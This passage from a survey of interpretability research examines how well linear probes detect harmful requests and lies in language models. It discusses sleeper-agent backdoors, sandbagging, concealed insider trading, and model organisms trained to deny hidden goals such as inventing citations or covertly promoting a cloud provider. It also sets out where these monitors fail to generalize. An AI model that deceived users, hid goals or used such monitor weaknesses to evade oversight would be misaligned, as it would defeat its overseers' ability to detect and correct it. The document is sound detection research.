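Larger rotations of the harm direction can make a probe transfer less well between models. In Gemma 3, Llorente-Saguer found that the direction rotated by 73° between the base and chat models. The base model's probe still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, but its catch rate at 1% false positives was 17.5%, compared with 75% for a probe trained on the chat model.

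Two directions can be just as far apart within a single model. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to the largest value of each coordinate across a prompt's tokens (max-pooling) and another to the last token of the chat template. At the same layer, they were 73° apart on average, while unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. Both directions had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even on each other's activations. Removing the last-token direction and retraining changed the max-pooled probe's AUROC by at most 0.02.

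Some of this angle could come from the pooling method. Suppose harmful words raise one coordinate and lower another by the same amount, so that the direction at those tokens is (1, −1). Max-pooling keeps the increase but loses the decrease, because it takes the second coordinate from some other token where the value is higher. The max-pooled direction is then (1, 0), which is 45° away, even though the model has only one direction for harm. Max-pooled values can also reflect prompt length, since the maximum over more tokens tends to be higher.

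Max-pooling combines signals from the whole request, while the other method reads the last token of the template, where the model prepares its answer. Arditi and colleagues also built their refusal direction from that last token. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions belong to one feature or two. Either way, researchers need to specify the model, layer, tokens and pooling method for "the harm direction" to have a definite meaning.

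Llorente-Saguer also argues that each method finds a concentrated signal. After the max-pooled direction was removed from the chat models' max-pooled activations, a newly trained probe averaged an AUROC of only 0.598. This is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems, because the removed direction was the difference between the class means. Removing it makes the means equal, and linear probes usually fail when the means are equal, even if the concept was originally spread over many coordinates.

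### Harmful requests and harmful answers

A model can recognise a harmful request and safely refuse it, so detecting harmful requests is a different task from predicting harmful answers. Li and colleagues trained one probe to detect harmful requests and another to predict unsafe answers, both reading the last token before the answer. In one example, a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declined. The request probe correctly gave a high score (0.998), and the answer probe correctly gave a low one (0.069).

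Across 1,000 prompts, the answer probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.983. This score is easier to reach than it appears, because half the prompts were harmless and only 49 answers were unsafe. If all 49 followed harmful requests, a probe that detected harmful requests perfectly but could not tell safe answers from unsafe ones would score 0.76. The AUROC among the 500 harmful requests alone is more informative. It was 0.973 for Llama and between 0.810 and 0.898 for the other three models.

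These probes might have learned which topics a model tends to answer, rather than anything about its decision. Fine-tuning experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that the activations contain more than the topic. In models with weakened refusals, the harm probe at the end of the template separated the harmful requests the model answered from those it refused with median AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96, compared with 0.45 to 0.68 on the original model's activations for the same requests. Since the requests were the same, the gain must have come from the change in the model.

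Other language models produced the labels for unsafe answers, and these models may share the same mistakes. In an earlier version of Li and colleagues' experiment, item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both training and test data. The results for answer probes above come from a corrected version.

Their tests on requests that interleave English with another language gave scores near chance. Harm probes trained on English had an average AUROC between 0.46 and 0.55 on each of the four models, and retraining on ten languages lowered the overall average by only 0.006. The English prompts in the same test scored just as badly, between 0.47 and 0.58, so these results do not establish that harmful intent cannot be linearly decoded outside English. Something other than language, such as the labels or the way the researchers built the prompts, probably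 caused at least part of the failure. A clearer test would translate requests that a probe already classifies correctly in English and keep their labels fixed.

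## Is deception linearly decodable?

Linear probes separate lies from honest replies well when a prompt tells the model to lie. On models that researchers had trained to keep a secret, results in 2026 ranged from near chance to almost perfect. Both the probes and the test models differed between these experiments. Some of the models may not have learned that their denials were false, in which case those denials were not lies.

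### Probes trained on simple contrasts

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) tested linear probes in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They used models that Anthropic had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. They trained the probes on yes-or-no answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes had AUROCs above 0.99. But training had tied the harmful behaviour to one trigger, which may have made the triggered state unusually distinct. The study also did not test lie detection, because a model can write insecure code without asserting anything it believes to be false.

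Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested lie detection more directly in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on short factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. In the main tests, Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging), and the probes detected the deception with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999.

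In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt this probe at the UK AI Security Institute. They cut the last five words from every training statement, so the honest and dishonest copies contain the same text, which usually stops before it becomes true or false. The probe can therefore learn only how the instruction changes the activations. That change might reflect an intention to deceive or just the presence of an instruction to deceive.

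They also found an error in the original threshold. The published method averages the probe's score over a reply's tokens and sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless replies exceed it. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all harmless replies and set the threshold so that 1% of the tokens exceeded it, which gives long replies more weight. For example, if 98 replies of 500 tokens score 0 on every token and two replies of 10 tokens score 0.5 on every token, the short replies supply only 0.04% of the tokens. The pooled threshold is therefore 0, and both short replies exceed it, for a false-positive rate of 2%.

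With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a set of role-playing scenarios, down from 96%. The threshold error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

### Prompted lies in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues then tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with two billion to a trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through means such as pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

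Three of the detectors did not read the model's written reasoning:

- The contrast probe was the rebuilt version of the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The did-you-lie probe asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and read the activation at the "yes" or "no". Its training data came from models that had told the truth, lied and confessed, or lied and denied it.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asked 50 yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the lie and used the probabilities of the answers instead of activations.

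The three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81. A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning and the reply, usually did better. All four tended to do better on models that scored higher on a general capability index, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

The trend had large exceptions. The did-you-lie probe reached only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model by that index. On Gemma 4 31B, it reached 0.68 while the contrast probe reached 0.95, so one method can easily detect lies that another misses in the same model.

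### Why researchers need to verify belief

A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may still know that it is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to repeat the sentence without any belief about the sky's color. The reply is the same in all three cases, but only the first is a lie, so a lie detector should flag only that one. If researchers label all such replies as lies, a perfect detector will appear to fail, and a detector that picks up some side effect of the fine-tuning may appear to succeed.

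Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and its creators had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

Many existing model organisms are also versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about its own behaviour are unreliable. When the model was asked about hidden behaviours such as inventing citations, 17.5% to 20% of its answers were false confessions, even without any special training. The rate was at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

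Labels can also be wrong simply because the answer key is wrong. One benchmark counts an answer as a lie if the model gets a question about dangerous knowledge right under harmless framings and wrong under a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues checked the answer key with another model, whose judgments differed from the key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

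### Organisms that reason about their secrets

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, generated about 2,000 questions and collected the model's replies under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the replies, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on the edited replies without the system prompt.

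The hidden behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety, failing maths questions asked in English, and assuming the user is a woman. The model organisms acknowledged these behaviours in their written reasoning but denied them to the user. The tests counted a lie only if the reasoning showed the relevant belief.

The researchers had trained the models on reasoning text, so the models' reasoning might not reflect what they believed. To check, the researchers used tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. For example, a model translating "I went to the bakery" into French has to choose a masculine or feminine ending. The Qwen 3.5 organisms with a secret about gender used the trained gender in 60% of such cases, and the Qwen 3.6 organisms did so in 78%. An earlier organism, trained to believe that the user was female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

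Showing that a model believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can include only lies that they can expose in some other way. This excludes models that hide a belief everywhere, including in their reasoning, and their lies may also be harder for probes to detect.

On the new organisms, the three detectors that did not read the reasoning did much worse than on prompted lies:

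| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the researchers had set on ordinary instructions. The two probes rank the replies equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the contrast probe's balanced accuracy is 0.52, almost at chance. If its false-positive rate stayed at 1%, it would have caught only 5% of the lies.

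The detector that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison was biased in its favour because the researchers had kept only lies that were evident from the reasoning.

To test whether fine-tuning had caused the failures, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender secrets instead of training the secrets in. The contrast probe was still at chance in balanced accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.68, so it seems not to generalize to this kind of lie. The did-you-lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93, so its weaker results on the trained versions are more likely due to the fine-tuning.

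Both probes could be non-linear, because the researchers chose among a difference of means, logistic regression and a small neural network for each model. Being able to use a non-linear classifier on a single layer did not prevent the failures.

### A larger and more varied training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same organisms. Their training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Nearly all the lies contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on which model reads the transcript.

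About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Honest and dishonest first answers are each followed by "Yes" in some transcripts and "No" in others. The probe has to classify the final reply, so it cannot succeed just by detecting a dishonest first answer or the word "Yes".

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers:

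- The linear probe is a logistic regression at the last token of the reply, fitted separately at each layer. The final score averages the layers.
- The MLP probe does the same with a small neural network at each layer.
- The covariance probe combines all six layers at every token of the final exchange. It uses the average activation and the way its components vary together across tokens.
- The transformer probe uses attention to combine information across both tokens and layers.

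For the 27-billion-parameter organisms, the linear probe has about 31,000 trainable parameters in total, while each of the other probes has between four and eight million.

The researchers asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals that only other organisms had. It denied both, so its denials of its own goal were lies and its other denials were honest. They removed the reasoning from the transcript, added "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". They had trained a separate set of probes on each organism's activations for FIBS, but not on its hidden-goal lies. The table gives AUROCs, including those for an eighth organism that they trained themselves:

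| Hidden behaviour | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects animals without saying so | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
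| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Promotes a cloud provider, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

These results count against the possibility that a probe trained on FIBS detects only contradictions between a reply and earlier text. The transcripts contain no evidence of the hidden goal, so the denial does not contradict any earlier text.

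The linear result also suggests that the layers contain a lie direction. In the earlier model of lying, an activation is b·u + a·v + ab·t, where b is +1 if the language model believes its denial was truthful and −1 if not, and a is +1 for the answer "Yes" and −1 for "No". Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" changes the score of a linear probe with weights w by 2w·v + 2b(w·t). The belief term b·u cancels, so this difference depends on the language model's belief only if the layer has a lie direction t. The argument is not strict, because Hollinsworth and colleagues put each score through a logistic function before subtracting, so the belief term may not cancel completely.

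### The same denial, true or false

In the test of identical denials described in the introduction, the transformer probe separated the two organisms' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It detected 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%.

The comparison is even closer in the Bird Labs organism, because the same weights produce both the lie and the honest denial. If the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about graphics processors towards Bird Labs and denies doing so. If "free" replaces "enterprise" in the prompt, the model has no such goal. At a threshold that allows 2% false positives on enterprise prompts, the transformer probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones.

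The AUROC for the free denials was still 0.75, although it would be close to 0.5 if nothing distinguished them from denials of other goals. The probe may respond slightly to the topic, or to a trace of the goal that remains when the goal is inactive.

The probes failed on the organism that underperforms at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not believe it has the goal of underperforming when it answers questions about that goal. In its reasoning, the organism writes that it has been trained to underperform, whereas other organisms state their secrets directly, as in "I know the user is male". The transformer probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation began with the organism answering a maths question.

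This explanation fits, but one could also use it to excuse a probe that simply missed a lie. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the original denials. It read all 64 layers and more tokens than the probe, so the activations held some relevant information that the probe did not extract. The oracle also performed worst on this organism, which gives the explanation some support.

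The transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, but at 2% false positives it caught a median of only 40% of the lies. Comparing the probabilities that the organism gave to "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question worked about as well, with the same median AUROC and 39% of the lies caught. Much of the information about lying may therefore have already reached the model's output by that point.

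### Data, layers or non-linearity?

The did-you-lie probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these organisms, and the new transformer probe reached 0.94 in the closest comparison that Hollinsworth and colleagues could make. Here they left the reasoning in and read the denial without a follow-up question. They also scored their linear probes one layer at a time:

| Probe | Four organisms with hidden agendas | Gender secrets | Maths | Median |
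|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-you-lie | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Linear, one layer, trained on FIBS: highest | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Linear, one layer, trained on FIBS: lowest | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Transformer, trained on FIBS | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The highest and lowest values come from the four deepest of the six layers, and the best layer may differ between columns. The new training data may explain a gain of up to 0.11, the difference between the did-you-lie probe and the best single-layer linear probe. But the researchers chose that layer using the test results, and there was no gain at the worst layer. The two studies also used different questions and different honest controls, so the training data may not account for all of the improvement. The rest of the gap, between 0.09 and 0.21, comes from replacing a single-layer linear probe with the transformer,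 which adds layers, tokens and non-linearity at once.

In the four-probe comparison, non-linearity alone contributed little on these organisms. The linear and MLP probes read the same token in the same layers, and their medians were 0.90 and 0.89. A linear probe that averaged six layers and used the follow-up question came within 0.01 of the transformer probe. This suggests that most of the improvement came from using more layers and reading at a better position, though no experiment changed these one at a time.

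Reading more tokens made a bigger difference in a test by Hollinsworth and colleagues. They found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts, then gave it a hint pointing to another answer. If the model followed the hint, they counted its answer as contrary to its belief. With the reasoning removed, the linear and MLP probes caught at most 42% of these cases on any model, at a threshold set for 5% false positives on honest transcripts from FIBS. The transformer probe caught 53% to 97% on all but the two models with the fewest active parameters.

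Thresholds also transferred less well for the simpler probes. Chinese models sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions that they answer truthfully on other attempts. On every model except the smallest, all four probes separated the false answers from the truthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98. But with thresholds set on FIBS, the linear probe flagged only 17% of Kimi K3's false answers and the MLP probe 43%, while the other two flagged all of them. None of the four flagged an honest answer. The difference between false and honest answers was therefore linearly decodable, but the linear probe's threshold was in the wrong place.

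The clearest gap in AUROC between probes was on SHADE-Arena, where an agent works on a task for a user while secretly pursuing another. On Kimi K3, the AUROCs were 0.89 for the linear probe, 0.94 for the MLP, and 0.98 for the covariance and transformer probes. On the other large models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another.

More data helped there, but the last increase, from 39,000 to about 153,000 training transcripts, raised the linear probes' AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.007 on the three largest models. The transformer gained 0.004 to 0.026, and the MLP gained 0.175 on Kimi K3. At 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005, so half the families already provided most of the benefit of variety.

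A useful next test would be to train a linear probe on all six layers jointly, averaging over the same tokens as the covariance probe. If it matched the covariance probe on the hints and on Kimi K3, the linear probes' weakness there would be due to their limited input rather than their linearity.

Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that FIBS is mostly artificial. FAR.AI, the organisation behind it, followed up in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic dataset of more realistic scenarios in which models act as agents in several domains. Researchers can use it to test new probes trained on these scenarios and to measure how well the FIBS probes work on them as the models get larger.

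### One deception direction or several?

The contrast probe's direction separated honest from dishonest answers to trivia questions, but it was a poor guide to whether the same model was denying a gender secret. This suggests that a model can represent different kinds of lies differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite work by Natarajan and colleagues and by Boxo and colleagues suggesting that models represent forms of deception in different ways, or along many linear directions at once.

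A single linear probe can score well on a mixture of lies even if each kind of lie has its own direction. Suppose each kind shifts activations by four noise standard deviations along its own direction, at right angles to the others. A probe for one kind has an AUROC of 0.998 on that kind and 0.5 on the rest. With four kinds, a probe along the sum of their directions captures half of each shift and has an AUROC of 0.92 on every kind. With 16 kinds, this falls to 0.76. An AUROC of about 0.9 on varied lies could therefore come from one moderately strong direction shared by all lies or from several stronger directions, each specific to one kind.

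Training on more varied lies has not settled whether deception is linearly decodable. Cooney and colleagues retrained the contrast probe on the more varied contrasts of Natarajan and colleagues. Its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, but the change varied widely between models. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

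A probe's name is also not much of a guide to what it detects. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Some probes that their developers called deception probes were in effect trained on examples of lying.

The follow-up question may make different lies look alike. Inventing a citation and hiding knowledge of the user's gender are different acts, but in both cases, answering "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" is a false statement about the previous reply. The model could represent the original lies along different directions and the false "Yes" along a single one. On the larger Qwen models, every probe did better on political falsehoods with a follow-up question and the comparison of "Yes" and "No", which is consistent with this idea.

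Researchers could test this by training a linear probe on one kind of lie and applying it to another, both at the original lie and after the follow-up question about honesty. If the probe worked on the second kind of lie only after the follow-up, the shared direction would represent the answer about honesty rather than the original deception.

### When the model believes the falsehood

Linear probes can almost perfectly distinguish a model trained to give wrong answers from one trained to give correct answers, even when neither is lying. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the two copies' activations with an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the models, and they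 reached 0.9997 in Pythia-1.4B.

Zolfaghari does not claim that the models still knew the right answers, and calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" to distinguish it from strategic deception. The separation appeared so early in the network that it is unlikely to reflect a conflict between a known truth and a false statement. A control experiment also showed that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace regardless of what the training data contain. Probes could detect this trace from the first layer with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00.

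Other measurements suggested that this trace was largely separate from the signal for wrong answers. The wrong-answer signal carried over to questions from another dataset in four of the models, but its AUROC dropped to near chance when the original questions were paraphrased. A probe that detected when a model knowingly says something false should not depend so heavily on the wording of the question.

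The tests of hidden goals are less prone to this problem, because the lies and honest denials in each comparison come from the same fine-tuned model. The exception is the comparison between two models that give identical denials but have different weights. The comparison of enterprise and free customers uses the same weights for both.

If a model states a falsehood that it believes, a perfect lie probe should classify the statement as honest. A truth probe should classify it as true, since the probe can detect only what the model represents as true. Neither probe can reveal the mistake if the model has no information that contradicts the belief. A probe might still detect the unusual training that produced the belief, but that would be evidence about the model's history, not about the statement.

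Personas make it harder to say what a model believes. When Ghosh had models answer as a scholar from 1500, truth probes shifted towards "true" on false claims that people believed at the time. A lie detector that compared the model's assertions with such a probe would therefore tend not to flag these claims as lies. That would be correct if the model had adopted the scholar's beliefs, but a mistake if it was only acting and still represented the modern view elsewhere. The Bird Labs organism raises the same question, since its goal is active for one kind of customer and apparently absent for another.

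One proposal is to measure how deeply a model holds a belief. The newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of october 2025* describes a study that implanted 24 invented facts by three methods, including persuasive system prompts and direct edits to the model. The study tests whether a model applies the fact in related contexts, whether the belief survives challenges, and whether linear probes classify it as true. The behavioural tests are more useful than the probes for evaluating lie detectors, because if one linear probe is used to help decide what a model believes, a second may agree with it only because it makes the same mistake.

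## Why does a probe that works on its training data fail on new data?

A deception probe can fail on a new dataset because no direction in the layer separates the new lies from honest replies, or because one does but training found a different direction. The best-studied failures are of the second kind, and Cover's counting argument shows why they are easy to produce.

### Training labels that leave a new point open

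Many hyperplanes can separate the same training examples and still disagree about the next one. Cover called a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits every training label puts it on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side. This is the first case in Cover's recursion, where a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, and it covers C(P, N−1) of the C(P, N) separable dichotomies. If the training labels are equally likely to be any separable dichotomy, the probability that they leave the new point open is therefore

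C(P, N−1) / C(P, N).

For lines through the origin of a plane, a fraction 2/(2P) = 1/P of the separable dichotomies leave a new point's label open. The probe's direction w can turn through a full circle, and each training point cuts that circle at the two places where its score changes sign. The P points create 2P arcs, one for each separable dichotomy. A new point cuts only two of these arcs, so its label is open only if the training labels correspond to one of those two.

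Häberle and Bölcskei give Cover's limit for many dimensions. The probability is 1 as long as P is at most 2N, and 1/(P/N − 1) after that. The perceptron capacity is therefore also the number of examples at which the training labels begin to settle new points. For a probe with 4,096 weights:

| Training examples | New points that the labels leave open |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | all |
| 8,192 | 98% |
| 12,288 | 50% |
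| 45,056 | 10% |
| 413,696 | 1% |

When the training data doesn't determine a new example's label, a probe can still do better than chance, because the training method always picks one hyperplane and may pick a good one. Most deception probes are trained on far fewer examples than they have dimensions and still do well on new examples from the same source, so the hyperplane they learn is usually a good one for those examples.

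Häberle and Bölcskei's theory of low-dimensional data also extends this result. If the training points and the new point all come from one component of the data that spans s dimensions, s replaces N in the formula. With 231 labelled replies, the size of a training set discussed below, and all 4,096 dimensions, hyperplanes that fit the labels can put any new point on either side. If the activations filled only 100 dimensions, this would be true of 73% of new points, and with 15 dimensions, only 7%. Both percentages allow the hyperplane an offset. These figures assume that a hyperplane separates the training set, which becomes harder with fewer dimensions.

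The extension also covers a new point from a component that reaches outside the span of the training data. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that the training data doesn't determine how such a point is classified, however many examples there are. Part of the new activation is at right angles to every training activation, so adding weight along that part changes the new point's score but none of the training scores. Logistic regression with a penalty on the length of w gives that part no weight, because the weight would make w longer without improving the fit. The new reply's score then depends only on the part of its activation that lies within the span of the training data.

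### How many examples a probe needs

Cover's formula does not include the distance between the two classes. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) derives one that does. The paper studies how a brain or an image classifier can learn a new visual concept from a few pictures. Its classifier averages m examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average, which is equivalent to the difference-of-means probe with its threshold halfway between the averages.

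The error on class a is the area under the standard normal curve to the right of the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D·m) + O_b/m + O_a].

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the centres of the two classes, divided by R_a².
- R_a² and R_b² are the sizes of the classes, measured as the average squared distance of an example from its class's centre. Their ratio creates a bias, because with few examples the boundary shifts towards the larger class.
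- D is the number of dimensions along which class a varies appreciably. This is a different measure from the effective dimension in manifold capacity.
- O_a and O_b are the signal-noise overlaps, which measure how much each class varies along the line between the two centres.

The formula assumes that each class is shaped roughly like a high-dimensional ellipsoid and that test examples come from the same two classes as the training examples. Using the activations of a trained image network, the classifier distinguished pairs of new concepts with 92.0% accuracy after one picture of each and 98.6% after five. The formula works well within its assumptions, and it predicted which pairs would be hard to distinguish.

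Learning from few examples is easier when a class varies in many directions (a high dimension D), although this lowers manifold capacity. The random deviations of one example are then nearly perpendicular to those of another, so they add little noise when the examples are compared.

*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* adds a noise term that the formula leaves out. This term is divided by m and accounts for variation that the two classes share. The term matters for deception because lies and honest replies about the same topics should vary in similar ways. If both classes have the same shape, it equals 1/(D·m).

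Suppose a lie shifts the activation by 4σ relative to an honest reply, against noise of standard deviation σ in each of 4,096 dimensions. The best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.998, but S is only 16/4,096. With the extra term included, the formula gives:

| Examples of each class | Error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% |

For round clouds of equal size, the noise from having few examples equals the permanent noise when m = 1 + 2/S, which is 513 here. A faint concept therefore takes many more examples to learn than a prominent one, even if a probe with the right direction would read both equally well.

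The term O_a is not divided by m, so adding examples does not reduce it. A difference-of-means probe cannot avoid it, whereas a maximum-margin classifier can tilt away from directions in which the classes vary. Sorscher and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well up to roughly eight examples per class, and that the maximum-margin method did better with more. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026) cites a later error bound by Wakhloo and colleagues in which more examples likewise remove some terms but not those that come from the overlap of signal and noise.

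### The best direction for one dataset

Training on more examples from the same source brings a probe closer to the best direction for that source, but that direction can work poorly on other sources. Suppose lies in the training data differ from honest replies along two perpendicular directions. One reflects a surface cue, such as starting with "No", and separates lies from honest replies by 4 noise standard deviations. The other reflects deception in general and separates them by 2. The best probe for this data weights the two directions 4 to 2 and has an AUROC of 0.999 on it.

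In a new dataset, the surface cue still varies but is unrelated to lying, and the same probe's AUROC falls to 0.74. If the cue varies three times as much there as it did in training, the AUROC falls to 0.59. A probe that used only the general direction would score 0.92 on both datasets, but training doesn't produce that probe because one that also uses the cue does better on the training data. The weights would stay at 4 to 2 even with unlimited training data from the first source.

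### Role-play probes on new kinds of deception

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The training set contained role-playing scenarios in which the model had a chance to lie, with 172 deceptive and 59 honest replies left after they removed ambiguous ones. The other three datasets tested whether the model reported its insider trading honestly, whether it confirmed a false denial of that trading, and whether it was sandbagging.

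They averaged the activations at layer 15 over each reply, rescaled them, and kept the first 100 principal components of the role-play data. All the probes were logistic regressions. The table gives AUROCs:

| New dataset | Trained on role-play, all dimensions | Trained on role-play, selected components | Trained on the new dataset, 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading: report | 0.706 | 0.929 (15 components) | 0.936 |
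| Insider trading: confirmation | 0.874 | – (8 components) | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 (14 components) | 0.869 |

The last column shows that a linear probe can detect all three kinds of deception from the same 100 components. These components come from the role-play data, so the signal lies within the span of the training activations. If it lay outside that span, no amount of role-play data could have helped.

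A probe trained on the new data could still have succeeded by learning that dataset's own surface cues. The results in the middle column make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because Yoo and Skapars fitted those probes' weights only on role-play and used labels from the new dataset only to choose components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on the new dataset and stopped when the gain fell below 0.001. They then tested the probes on examples they had not used for the selection. These probes must therefore detect something that distinguishes lies from honest replies in both datasets.

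So a direction that works on the new data exists, and role-play data can produce it once the other components are removed. The ordinary probe failed to find that direction, and a non-linear probe trained on the same role-play data could fail in the same way. Anthropic saw comparable losses when its researchers fine-tuned whole language models, instead of training linear probes, to answer whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies but left it at about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds absent from training.

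Choosing components by variance or by probe weight did not reliably find the ones that transferred. The highest-variance components did as well as the same number of selected components only on the insider-trading confirmations, the easy case. The components weighted most heavily by the role-play probe worked no better than using every dimension.

Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the new data also failed in two of the three cases. For sandbagging, the AUROC was below 0.5. A likely explanation is that some components separate lies from honest replies in both datasets but in opposite directions. Such a component helps a probe trained on sandbagging, but a weight learned from role-play has the wrong sign for sandbagging and makes detection worse.

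If the new kind of deception is unknown, there are no labeled examples of it to use for choosing components. Yoo and Skapars asked GPT-5-mini to describe each component from the eight role-play examples at either end of it, and to rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs. A role-play probe restricted to those 19 reached an AUROC of 0.881 on insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the probe that used components selected with labels. On sandbagging, it reached only 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap.

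The descriptions suggest that the ordinary probe failed because it gave the most weight to a component that contrasted denying with admitting and depended heavily on the word "No". Another component, which helped with both hard datasets, contrasted deflecting a question with giving details. A language model wrote these descriptions after reading a few examples, and Yoo and Skapars did not test them by intervening on the probed model. Their experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one training set.

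### Changing the instructions in the training data

Another way to help a probe learn the right direction is to change the contrast it learns from. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this with the contrast probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues by writing pairs of honest and deceptive instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment and lying under pressure. They also wrote pairs for harmless behaviours and pairs that varied only the general wording.

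Across 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of factual statements 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and all the training statements were short facts, so the result doesn't show that training data matter little in general.

The researchers then tested the probes on ten deception datasets:

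| Dataset | Standard instructions | Best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The standard probe's AUROC of 0.374 means it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. In one example, the model played a company spokesperson and told the truth when the role called for a lie, and the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag departures from such a role as deceptive.

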